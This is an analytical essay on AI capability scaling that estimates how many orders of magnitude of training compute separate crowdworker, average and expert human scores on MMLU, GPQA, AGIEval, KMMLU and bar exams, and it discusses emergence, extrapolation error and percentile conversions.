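Practice lowers the compute at which models rise above chance by a factor of 23, or 1.4 OOMs, which is as large as the whole gap between Curie and Davinci. For example, without practice, models of every size in the open Pythia family scored at chance. After practice, their scores rose with compute much as those of newer families did.

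### Is the jump real?

Researchers call an ability emergent when models stay near chance up to some scale and then improve sharply. MMLU looks like a clear example, but the jump in scores has several explanations, and more than one could be true.

The simplest explanation is that the original study tested too few models. We can draw the S-shaped curve introduced earlier through Curie's 26.0% and Davinci's 43.9%, which are 1.4 OOMs apart in training compute. The curve predicts 25.2% for Babbage, which scored 24.9%, and even less for Ada. The four GPT-3 scores therefore fit a smooth curve and can't show a sudden jump.

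In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto argue more broadly that models improve smoothly with compute. They collected eight test scores for 77 base models from 21 families and found that one weighted average of the tests accounts for nearly 80% of the differences between models. Within each family, this general score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. Several supposedly emergent abilities, plotted against such measures, followed a smooth S-shaped curve that Ruan and colleagues could predict from models weaker than Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta. But a family can improve on this average while remaining at chance on MMLU, as Pythia did, because the other seven tests contribute too.

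Another possible explanation is that the sharp rise comes from using accuracy as the measure. Accuracy on a question doesn't improve until the correct letter becomes the most probable one, so it could hide gradual progress. Schaeffer and colleagues, who made this argument, suggested the Brier score instead, which improves as a model gives the right answer more probability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried this on MMLU, and the sharp rise remained. That makes sense if models that haven't learned to answer by letter aren't gradually approaching the right one. The same researchers note that smaller models tend to have a strong preference for the letter A.

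The model-ladder results settle part of the dispute, I think in favour of a real jump in scores when models answer by letter, because the rise appears within single training runs that researchers could check at many points.

Models gain the skill of answering by letter suddenly, but their underlying knowledge grows without a similar jump. The same models' scores on the answer text follow a curve that can be predicted from much smaller models.

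### How firmly we can place chance

Models that have had little practice on exam questions and answer by letter start to score above chance at roughly 10^22 FLOP. The fit to the older base models gives 1.3 × 10^22, the two large models in the ladder study give 1.2 and 1.3 × 10^22, and Curie was still at chance at about 1.2 × 10^22. These models come from several developers and were trained on different text, so their agreement is some evidence for the estimate. The agreement is also partly luck, because fitting a line with a sharp corner always gives an exact-looking starting point, even when the real scores rise gradually from chance.

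This value holds only under those conditions. It drops to 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP with 64,000 practice questions, and UnifiedQA was already above chance at 1.8 × 10^20. Developers now routinely include such material in training, so a new model could score above chance at well below 10^22 FLOP without having more knowledge than an old one.

Practice lets models rise above chance with less training compute, but it also lets them reach higher scores with less, so the distance between the two does not grow by the same amount. The smallest UnifiedQA model and Davinci are 3.2 OOMs apart, but 1.5 of those only separate Davinci from the UnifiedQA model that matched its score. The distance is meaningful only if the models at both ends had similar training and were scored the same way. Even then, the crowdworkers' 34.5% is a better starting mark than chance, because a rising curve crosses it at a definite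 point.

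## From crowdworker to expert scores: counting the orders of magnitude

The crowdworkers' 34.5% and the expert estimate of 89.8% are 55.3 points apart. The scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models of 2020 and 2023, fall within that gap and are 42.5 points apart. We can therefore measure most of the gap directly, but the rest depends on how we extrapolate below GPT-3 and above GPT-4.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4

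OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an MMLU score of 86.4% for the base model, before the extra training that turned it into a chatbot. That training probably makes little difference to this score, because the base model and the chatbot did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice questions from the other exams OpenAI tried. OpenAI gave the model five solved examples with each question, much as Hendrycks and colleagues did with GPT-3, so the GPT-4 and GPT-3 scores are comparable.

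GPT-4's training compute is much less certain than its score. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* includes graphs that plot compute, but only relative to GPT-4's own, so the absolute figure can't be read from them. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. It calls this a rough estimate, based on much less information than it has for most models in its database.

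GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, so the distance between the two models is

2.1 × 10^25 / 3.14 × 10^23 ≈ 67, and log 67 ≈ 1.8 OOMs.

The ratio is 26, or 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval and 140, or 2.1 OOMs, at the top. We don't know GPT-4's compute to within a factor of five, but this adds less than one OOM of uncertainty to the count.

The 1.8 OOMs of training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4 understate the distance from crowdworker to expert scores. GPT-3 was already 9.4 points above the crowdworkers, and GPT-4 was still 3.4 points below the expert estimate.

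### Extending the line to both human scores

The simplest correction assumes that accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. GPT-4 gained 42.5 points over 1.82 OOMs, or 23.3 points per OOM. At that rate, 34.5% lies 0.4 OOMs below GPT-3, and 89.8% lies 0.15 OOMs above GPT-4. The whole distance is

55.3 / 23.3 ≈ 2.4 OOMs.

The S-shaped curve from the first section accounts for the flattening at both ends, which a straight line ignores. To use it, we first convert each accuracy to a value p by subtracting 25 points and dividing by 75, so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. We then take the logit of p, which is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). If scores follow the S-curve, their logits rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and we can extend that line instead.

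| | Accuracy | Chance-corrected accuracy | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 34.5% | 0.127 | −1.93 |
| GPT-3 | 43.9% | 0.252 | −1.09 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 0.819 | 1.51 |
| Expert estimate | 89.8% | 0.864 | 1.85 |

From GPT-3 to GPT-4 the logit rises by 2.60 over 1.82 OOMs, which is 1.42 per OOM. From the crowdworkers to the experts it rises by 3.78, so the distance is

3.78 / 1.42 ≈ 2.7 OOMs.

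On the curve, the crowdworkers' score corresponds to about 8 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, 0.6 orders of magnitude below GPT-3. The expert estimate corresponds to about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 0.2 orders of magnitude above GPT-4.

Uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute affects the estimated compute gap between crowdworker and expert scores more than the choice between a straight line and an S-curve does. Across Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4's compute, the straight line gives a gap of 1.8 to 2.8 orders of magnitude and the S-curve gives 2.1 to 3.1.

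We can check the lower end against Curie, the next smaller GPT-3 model, which scored 26.0% with about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The S-curve through GPT-3 and GPT-4 predicts 28.2% for Curie, which is slightly too high. If we instead interpolate between Curie and GPT-3, the crowdworker score of 34.5% falls 0.4 to 0.7 OOMs below GPT-3, depending on whether we use logits or plain accuracy. This range agrees well with the other two figures and doesn't depend on GPT-4's compute.

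The distance from chance is less definite. The straight line reaches 25% at about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, 2.8 OOMs below the expert estimate, but the S-curve never reaches 25%. The older base models in the previous section began to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 3.4 OOMs below the expert estimate. On these figures, a model needs 0.4 to 1 OOM more compute to get from guessing to the crowdworkers' score, and another 2.4 to 2.7 to match the experts.

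Training methods also improved in the three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The count in raw FLOP assumes that compute was the only important difference between the two models, so it wrongly attributes the gains from better methods to compute.

### The slope within model families

A fairer test compares models of different sizes that were built and trained in nearly the same way. Meta's Llama models suit this because Meta published their sizes, training data and scores. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) describes four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes four more, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers the three sizes of Llama 3.1.

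The table gives training compute, estimated by the 6ND rule, and five-shot MMLU scores. The last column shows how steeply scores rise from the next smaller model in the same family.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score | Points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 4.0 × 10^22 | 35.1% | – |
| Llama 1 13B | 7.8 × 10^22 | 46.9% | 41 |
| Llama 1 33B | 2.7 × 10^23 | 57.8% | 20 |
| Llama 1 65B | 5.5 × 10^23 | 63.4% | 19 |
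| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 45.3% | – |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.6 × 10^23 | 54.8% | 35 |
| Llama 2 34B | 4.1 × 10^23 | 62.6% | 19 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 68.9% | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 69.4% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 83.6% | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 87.3% | 5 |

Llama 1 gained 25 points per order of magnitude of training compute between its smallest and largest models, and Llama 2 gained 24. Both are close to the 23 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Llama 3.1 gained only 10 points per order of magnitude.

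Llama 3.1's scores start where Llama 2's stop, so much of this drop is the flattening we expect near the top of an S-curve. But the drop is sharper than the GPT curve predicts. On that curve, going from 69.4% to 87.3% takes 0.9 OOMs of compute, whereas the Llama 3.1 models took 1.7. The curve also predicts a score of 90.0% at the 405B model's compute. The model scored 2.7 points lower, even though Meta released it more than a year after GPT-4.

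Mistakes in MMLU's answer key explain little of this slowdown. If we lower the ceiling from 100% to 96% to allow for them, the logit of Llama 3.1's score still rises only half as fast between its two larger models as between its two smaller ones.

Differences in training are a better explanation. The Llama 3.1 scores are for chatbot versions, while those for Llama 1 and 2 are for base models, and chatbot training can raise an MMLU score. Brief fine-tuning on instructions raised Llama 1 65B's score from 63.4% to 68.9%. Meta also used the 405B model to improve the smaller Llama 3.1 models during chatbot training. The smaller models' scores therefore depend partly on the 405B model's compute, which the table doesn't include in their totals. This makes the slope look shallower than it would if the smaller models had been trained without the 405B model.

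The slopes within these families are also too steep because the models in each family train on roughly the same amount of text whatever their size. The small ones therefore see far more text per parameter than is efficient. Meta does this deliberately, because a small model is cheaper to run once trained. According to the scaling law in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the best use of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is about 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, almost exactly what Meta chose for its largest model. By the same law, the compute used for the 8B model would have been best spent on roughly 60 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. That model would probably have scored higher, making the rise to the 405B model smaller.

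That hypothetical model is close to Llama 2 70B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. This may partly explain why Llama 3.1 8B, with newer data and chatbot training, only matched Llama 2 70B at about the same training compute. In the two older families, Llama 1 13B and Llama 2 7B also used nearly the same compute and scored within two points of each other.

Since the families roughly join up, we can add their pieces together to get a second count from crowdworkers to experts.

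| Part of the score range | Models | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 34.5% to 68.9% | Llama 1, then Llama 2 for the last few points | 1.42 |
| 68.9% to 87.3% | Llama 3.1 | 1.75 |
| 87.3% to 89.8% | Llama 3.1, with its last slope extended | 0.53 |
| Total | | 3.70 |

The first 34 points take 1.4 OOMs of training compute and the remaining 21 take 2.3. The total of 3.7 OOMs is one more than the S-curve through GPT-3 and GPT-4 gives. This makes sense because better methods helped GPT-4 cover the distance with less compute, while each part of the Llama count holds training methods nearly fixed. The last half OOM is the least reliable because it rests on a single slope between two models.

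The compute needed at the lower end also varies between model families. Touvron, Martin and colleagues also list MMLU scores for two other open families, MPT and Falcon. MPT 7B scored 26.8% and Falcon 7B 26.2%, both near chance, while Llama 2 7B scored 45.3% with about the same number of parameters. These models were trained on different amounts of data, but the differences are too small to explain a gap of about 19 points. At 30 to 40 billion parameters the gap is smaller, with MPT at 46.9%, Falcon at 55.4% and Llama 2 at 62.6%.

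The general capability score that Ruan and colleagues calculated from eight tests also rises at very different rates across model families. Each OOM adds 0.52 to the score in Llama 2, 0.38 in Llama 1, 0.17 in Pythia and 0.13 in OPT, an older family from Meta. Any figure for "points per OOM" therefore applies to a particular way of training models, and we shouldn't expect it to hold for the next family.

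### How well the curve predicts new scores

Both counts extend a curve beyond the models that produced it. David Owen's 2023 study for Epoch AI, the source of the S-curve in the first section, tested the accuracy of such extrapolation on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Owen fitted the curve to smaller models and compared its predictions with the scores of larger ones. The average error of six points applies to models with up to ten times more compute than those used for the fit, and errors grew with the size of the extrapolation.

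The method doesn't work if all the smaller models score near chance, because their scores then contain almost no information about when improvement will start or how steep it will be. This was the case on MMLU in 2020, when three of the four GPT-3 models scored near chance. Nobody could have used their scores to forecast the largest model's 43.9% or GPT-4's 86.4%.

An error in a human score shifts its estimated position on the compute axis more where model scores rise slowly with compute. In the middle of the climb, where scores rise about 20 points per OOM, a six-point error shifts the estimate by 0.3 OOMs. Between Llama 3.1's two larger models, scores rise only 5 points per OOM, so even a two-point error shifts it by 0.4 OOMs. We can therefore place the crowdworkers' 34.5% fairly well and the experts' 89.8% only roughly.

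Owen's forecast for BIG-Bench has a similar spread. He expected models to pass the human level, which he took as 80%, at around 6 × 10^25 FLOP of adjusted compute, but he allowed up to 5 × 10^26 for a 90% chance of passing it. The two figures are almost an order of magnitude apart, and the forecast is for an average over many tasks. He could predict more than half of the individual tasks to within 10%, but some errors were much larger, particularly on multiple-choice tasks.

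Developers have reported better forecasts for their own models. Before training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta predicted its score on the challenge set of ARC, the school science test from the previous section. As in the model-ladder study, Meta first predicted the probability of the correct answer from compute, using models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP, and then predicted accuracy from that probability. The forecast extrapolated across almost four OOMs and was only slightly too low. However, Meta fitted the relationship between probability and accuracy partly to Llama 2 models, which were trained with up to 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP and could already answer many of the questions correctly, so it didn't have to rely on the small models alone to work out how accuracy rises.

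OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its results on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. But the *GPT-4 Technical Report* warns that some abilities remain hard to predict. Such forecasts work best when one developer controls how the models are trained and has many small models from which to fit a trend. The count of orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and GPT-4 lacks both advantages because it comes from two models three years apart.

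### The first scores above 89.8%

In December 2023, Google claimed that Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, was the first to reach human-expert performance on MMLU. *Gemini* (2023) reports a score of 90.04%.

That score comes from an unusual procedure. Gemini Ultra answered each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the answers agreed, the most common one counted. Otherwise, the model's single most likely answer without written reasoning counted. Google chose the required level of agreement using MMLU's validation questions. Under the standard procedure, with five examples and no written reasoning, the same model scored 83.7%.

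| | Five examples | 32 samples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.04% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.29% |

Gemini Ultra was behind GPT-4 by 2.7 points on the standard test and ahead by about the same margin with 32 samples. The 32-sample procedure raised its score by 6.3 points, equivalent to 0.4 OOMs of training compute on the S-curve through GPT-3 and GPT-4. The extra computation happens when the model answers, so the training axis doesn't include it. The procedure also weakens the comparison with people, since exam candidates can't answer each question 32 times and submit their most common answer.

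The margin over the experts was also only 0.24 points, or 34 of 14,079 questions. Sampling error alone could move a score at this level by half a point either way, and the 89.8% expert score is partly based on guesses, so passing it doesn't seem very important.

Small changes in training data can have a larger effect than that. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, Gemini Ultra scored 87.8% with ten examples in the prompt. After Google trained it for another hundred steps on web extracts that correspond to HellaSwag's training questions, it scored 96.0% with one example. *Gemini* sensibly concludes that the make-up of the training data can affect such results, and calls for new tests whose questions haven't leaked.

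By mid-2024, a model had also passed the expert level on the standard test. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that June, at 89.9% with five examples, GPT-4o at 89.1% and Llama 3.1 405B at 87.3%. When the models saw no examples but wrote out their reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped to 88.3% and Llama 3.1 405B rose to 88.6%. Whether a model reached the expert level could therefore depend on the prompt format.

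We can't place either crossing reliably on the compute axis, because Google didn't publish Gemini Ultra's training compute and Epoch AI's data have no estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best-documented model near the expert score of 89.8% is still Llama 3.1 405B, which fell 2.5 points short with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so estimating the compute for exactly 89.8% requires extrapolating a curve.

MMLU scores have had little room to rise since 2024. An examinee who has never seen the answer key can score at most 95% to 97%, and the leading models that year were within about seven points of that ceiling. Models have improved a great deal since, and frontier models in 2026 presumably score between the expert score and the ceiling. Differences between their scores in that range are as likely to come from faulty questions, prompts and leaked answers as from knowledge of the 57 subjects.

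### A cross-check on GPQA

GPQA is a harder exam, and its human scores come from people who answered its questions. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each, and tried to make them impossible to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the main human results. Experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% excluding questions where they later recognised a flaw. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on average.

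Epoch AI has plotted model scores against compute for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Most models below 10^24 FLOP stay near chance or even fall below it, because they fail to follow the answer format. Mistral 7B, for example, scored 14%. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rise by about 12 points per OOM. If we combine that slope with the human scores on the full exam, the distance from skilled outsiders to experts is

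(65 − 34) / 12 ≈ 2.6 OOMs,

or 3.3 OOMs with the 74% figure. Both are in the same region as the counts for MMLU, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the slope and the human scores come from different sets of questions.

A question got into Diamond only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the outsiders who tried it answered wrongly. Because the questions were chosen this way, the experts' score on those same answers is 100% and the outsiders' score is too low. We can't use either score to predict how a new group of people would do.

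An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose any expert has a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in half of the full exam and a 40% chance in the other half, for an expected score of 65%. Two experts would both answer correctly on 81% of the easier questions and 16% of the harder ones. If only those questions are kept, 84% of them come from the easier half, and a third expert would score about 82% on them. This is higher than 65% because selection removed many of the harder questions, but lower than 100% because the first two experts answered some of the remaining questions correctly by luck.

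New experts should thus do better on Diamond than on the full exam, and new outsiders should do worse. The true distance on Diamond would then be more than 2.6 OOMs. If experts scored 82% and outsiders 30%, for instance, the distance would be 4.3 OOMs at 12 points per OOM. This assumes that the slope stays the same up to 82%, but no model with a compute estimate in Epoch AI's data had come close to that score; Llama 3.1 405B scored 51%.

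The slope is an average over models from many developers, and some models score far above or below the trend. GPT-4 scored 33% on Diamond in Epoch AI's tests with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from the following year, scored 42% with a twentieth of the compute. Epoch AI left out many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because it had no compute estimates for them. Epoch AI also found a steeper but noisier rise of 17 points per OOM on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems.

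GPQA's outsiders are also a very different group from MMLU's crowdworkers. They were highly skilled, had web access, and spent longer on each question than most exams would allow, but they still scored 34%, about the same as unspecialised workers on MMLU. If the compute gap mainly reflected general ability, it should be much smaller on GPQA, where both groups are strong. It isn't noticeably smaller, which suggests that on both exams the gap mostly reflects how far a specialist's knowledge goes beyond everyone else's.

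## Where the average test-taker falls

MMLU has no score for the average test-taker, but the results of many other exams are public. These results add a third human level between the crowdworkers and the experts. We can also use them to measure the gap between two models relative to the spread of human scores, as well as in questions answered correctly.

### Admission and licensing exams

*AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui et al., 2023) contains 8,062 questions from exams for entry to university, law school, the legal profession or the civil service. Many come from the Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam, which about 12 million students take each year. Others come from American exams such as the SAT, for university applicants, and the LSAT, for law school applicants. Each of the 20 tasks has a score for average test-takers and one for top test-takers, meaning the best 1%, or the best 10% on the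 Chinese lawyers' exam.

The table shows selected results from tests in which models wrote out their reasoning but saw no solved examples. Vicuna-13B is an open model made by fine-tuning Llama 1 13B on conversations that ChatGPT users shared.

| Exam | Average person | Top person | Vicuna-13B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao English | 69% | 91% | 67% | 84% | 93% |
| SAT mathematics | 66% | 94% | 36% | 71% | 95% |
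| LSAT reading | 56% | 91% | 44% | 62% | 85% |
| Gaokao history | 64% | 85% | 35% | 50% | 77% |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 56% | 91% | 21% | 23% | 34% |
| Gaokao physics | 71% | 94% | 17% | 30% | 46% |

GPT-4 beat the average test-taker on nine of the 20 tasks, ChatGPT on four and Vicuna on none. GPT-4 also beat the top 1% of test-takers on Gaokao English and SAT mathematics. But its average over all tasks was 58%, or 61% when it was given solved examples, compared with 67% for average test-takers and 91% for top ones.

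The compute needed to match an average test-taker varies widely between exams. Vicuna, whose base model took 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP to train, came within two points of the average on Gaokao English. GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, was still 25 points below the average in physics. GPT-4 used 2.4 OOMs more training compute than Vicuna's base model, which is almost the entire compute gap between crowdworker and expert scores on MMLU. Vicuna also learned from ChatGPT's answers, so it benefited from ChatGPT's training compute as well as its own.

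The human scores are approximate. For several exams, Zhong and colleagues took a typical candidate's official score and rescaled it so that full marks equal 100, which doesn't give the share of questions the candidate answered correctly. The average is 56% for all three LSAT sections and 66% for both parts of the SAT. The SAT figure corresponds to 1,056 points out of 1,600, but the lowest possible score is 400, and measured from there the same candidate would get 55%. A model that scores five points above the average on such an exam may therefore not have outperformed the typical candidate, although a 25-point lead is harder to dismiss.

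### Korean exams

*KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a Korean counterpart to MMLU with 45 subjects, provides a second set of averages. Most of its questions come from licence tests for technical and professional jobs, and some of these tests are open only to people with nine years' industry experience. Human results exist for about 90% of the source exams, and average accuracy was 62.6%. Son and colleagues say most of the licence tests require 80% to pass, so the average candidate would fail. They treat 80% as the minimum score for a human expert.

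None of the 27 models tested reached 62.6%. GPT-4 came closest with 59.95%. The best open model, Alibaba's Qwen-72B, scored 50.8% with about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute by the 6ND rule, while Llama 2 7B scored exactly 25% with 8.4 × 10^22. Between the two larger Llama 2 models, accuracy rose by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, and Yi, a Chinese model family, improved at the same rate. At that rate, Qwen-72B would need roughly ten times as much compute to reach 62.6%.

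However, 62.6% is too high a standard for these models because it is the human average over the source exams, while the test set contains only the questions with the lowest human accuracy, about a seventh of the full collection. If human accuracy on individual questions followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (a figure invented for illustration), people would average only 47% on the hardest seventh, and Qwen-72B would already have outscored them.

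Choosing the questions that people found hardest probably lowered the models' scores much less than people's. Son and colleagues found that models did about equally well whether human accuracy was high or low. So GPT-4 may well have done better than the average candidate would have on the questions it answered, even though it scored below the published average.

### From percentiles to standard deviations

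As with the medical licensing exam, we can convert percentiles to standard deviations (SDs) if scores follow a bell curve. The 84th percentile is one SD above the average, and the 98th is about two.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored 149 on the LSAT, around the 40th percentile. GPT-4 scored 161 without image input, around the 83rd. If scores follow a bell curve, the 40th percentile is 0.25 standard deviations (SDs) below the average and the 83rd is 0.95 above it, so the models are 1.2 SDs apart.

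Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, repeats this calculation for other exams. The gap is 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.0 on GRE quantitative, 1.4 on GRE verbal and 1.9 on Advanced Placement (AP) calculus. The five gaps average 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt assumes that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-3.5, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. He concludes that an OOM is worth around one SD, "with big error bars".

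The compute gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is uncertain because OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute for either model. Greenblatt relies on an estimate that GPT-3.5 took about a tenth as much as GPT-4. He adds that OpenAI charged about a twentieth as much per token for GPT-3.5, which suggests a much smaller model trained on a similar amount of text. Training a model this way uses compute somewhat inefficiently, so he puts the effective gap slightly above a factor of ten.

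MMLU provides a rough check. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. On the S-curve through GPT-3 and GPT-4, those scores are 0.8 OOMs of training compute apart. If that distance is right, one OOM corresponds to 1.5 SDs.

The gap depends even more on the choice of exams. On GRE writing, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored at the 54th percentile, a gap of zero. In the semi-final of the USA Biology Olympiad, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 32nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 99th or higher, a gap of at least 2.8 standard deviations.

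Some of the percentiles are also too coarse for this calculation, because AP exams award only whole grades from 1 to 5. In calculus, GPT-3.5's grade of 1 covers the bottom 7% of students, and GPT-4's grade of 4 covers the 43rd to 59th percentiles. The gap could be as small as 1.3 SDs or well over 2 SDs, depending on where the models fall within those ranges.

Scores near the maximum cause a different problem, because the test can't measure how much further ahead a model is once it has almost reached full marks. GPT-4 scored 165 out of 170 on the verbal GRE without image input and 169 with it. By the formula OpenAI used, those four points equal four questions on a 40-question test, yet they raise GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 from 1.4 to 2.0 SDs.

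Greenblatt also considers results outside these exams. Performance improved by about one standard deviation from OpenAI's o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3, both on the programming contest site Codeforces and in a mathematics competition for American high school students. OpenAI said that o3 took ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks a similar increase from o1-preview to o1 is plausible. Results from AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, suggest an improvement of 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute.

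Comparing human brain sizes gives an even higher rate, 2 to 6 SDs per tenfold increase in training compute. People whose brains are one SD larger, or about 12%, score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests on average. A tenfold increase in size is about 20 such steps (1.12^20 ≈ 10), so it would add 6 SDs if brain size were equivalent to training compute. Greenblatt gives this comparison less weight than the record of AI models, which is sensible because the comparison extrapolates from small differences between people to a brain ten times larger.

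### Who sits the exam

The average on an exam depends on who takes it. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, and placed that score at about the 90th percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives no source for this percentile. The score is close to the 90th percentile on a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, but most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. On the Illinois charts, the median score was equivalent to about 264 points in February and about 282 in July.

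Martínez recalculated the percentiles for other groups. For first-time candidates, he assumed that scores follow a bell curve and estimated its average and spread from official figures. The last column of the table converts each pair of percentiles to a gap in standard deviations.

| Comparison group | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published percentiles | 10th | 90th | 2.6 SDs |
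| July candidates | 1st | 68th | 2.8 SDs |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 2.4 SDs |
| People who passed | 0th | 45th | Not defined |

GPT-4's ranking drops from outstanding to slightly above average, and to just below average among people who qualified. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original test reject the lower ranking. But the February exam is clearly the wrong basis for comparing GPT-4 with law graduates in general.

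The gap between the two models hardly changes, though. They are 85 points apart whichever group we compare them with, so the gap in SDs depends only on how widely that group's scores spread. This problem therefore affects Greenblatt's method less than it affects a claim about the top 10%. But the gap on the bar exam is at least 2.4 SDs, twice the average across his five exams.

Martínez also found that GPT-4's score depended on the prompt. In the multiple-choice half of the exam, it answered 70.9% of questions correctly after a bare request to answer and 79.5% after a tailored prompt with solved examples. This moved it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates, a gain of about 0.8 SDs. At one SD per OOM, the same gain without a better prompt would require about 0.8 OOMs more training compute.

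GPT-4's score on the essay half is less reliable. The original graders were lawyers, but they compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from people who had passed, and did not report using an official marking scheme. Martínez points out that nobody knows what marks the sample answers received. His percentiles for the whole exam have the same weakness, because they assume the score of 298 is correct.

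First-time candidates average 143.8 on the 200-point scale of the bar exam's multiple-choice section, which we estimate corresponds to about 67% accuracy. The estimate extends a line through two GPT-4 results from different prompts, 70.9% (about 150 points) and 79.5% (about 164 points). *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) cites a lower range, 58% to 62%, as enough to pass in many states if the candidate does adequately on the rest of the exam. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) lists 45.1% for GPT-3.5 and 75.7% for GPT-4, so the average candidate falls between them, closer to GPT-4.

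### Accuracy, standard deviations and rank

The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 depends on both the exam and the unit of measurement. The next table shows it in three ways. The results are OpenAI's, without image input, except for the bar exam percentiles, which are Martínez's for first-time candidates.

| Exam | Gain as a share of the score scale | Gain in SDs | Share of test-takers ahead of the model |
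|---|---|---|---|
| SAT reading and writing | 7% | 0.4 | 13% to 7% |
| GRE quantitative | 25% | 1.0 | 75% to 38% |
| LSAT | 20% | 1.2 | 60% to 17% |
| GRE verbal | 28% | 1.4 | 37% to 4% |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 21% | 2.4 | 98% to 38% |

How far apart the two models look depends on which column is used. GPT-4 gained almost the same number of correct answers on both parts of the GRE, but this roughly halved the number of people ahead of it on the quantitative part and cut it by a factor of nine on the verbal part. The bar exam shows the largest gain in SDs, but GPT-4's rank there improved by a factor of only 2.6, compared with nine on the verbal GRE.

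The Redwood Research essay also proposes rank as an alternative to SDs. Going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement in rank. Greenblatt guesses that ten times as much effective compute can improve a model's rank 20-fold, once the model is in roughly the top quarter of a profession. The same increase would also allow three times as many copies of the model to run, each 1.25 times as fast. He uses both SDs and rank to forecast how far AI might surpass people after it automates AI research.

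Each additional SD above the average improves rank by a larger factor than the one before. In a profession of two million people, the average member ranks about 1,000,000th and someone one SD above the average ranks about 300,000th, an improvement by a factor of about three. Going from three SDs to four moves a person from about 2,700th to 63rd, a factor of more than 40. If each OOM of training compute adds one SD, a model's rank therefore improves by a larger factor with each OOM. If each OOM instead improves rank by a constant factor, each one adds fewer SDs than the last.

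Greenblatt thinks standard deviations (SDs) are the better measure overall, but that ranks may fit better around the level of the best people, because AI has historically taken longer to pass through that range than a constant rate in SDs would predict. Above the human range, he expects ranks to underestimate the rate of progress. In Go, for instance, he thinks the best program we could build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths' worth of people.

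### Why capability has no natural vertical axis

Exam scores can be used to rank candidates, but the size of the gap between scores depends on which questions the examiners include. If they add 50 easy sums to a difficult mathematics paper, the percentage gap between candidates shrinks, although nobody's ability has changed. Someone who answers six out of ten questions correctly is probably better at the subject than someone who answers four, but it would be odd to call them 50% better.

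Converting scores to SDs doesn't solve the problem. The conversion spaces ranks along an assumed bell curve, so it treats the step from average to one SD as equal to the step from one SD to two, but the exam results don't show that these steps reflect equal differences in ability. The size of an SD also depends on who takes the exam. If weaker candidates studied more and partly caught up, scores would bunch together, and the same two models would be more SDs apart.

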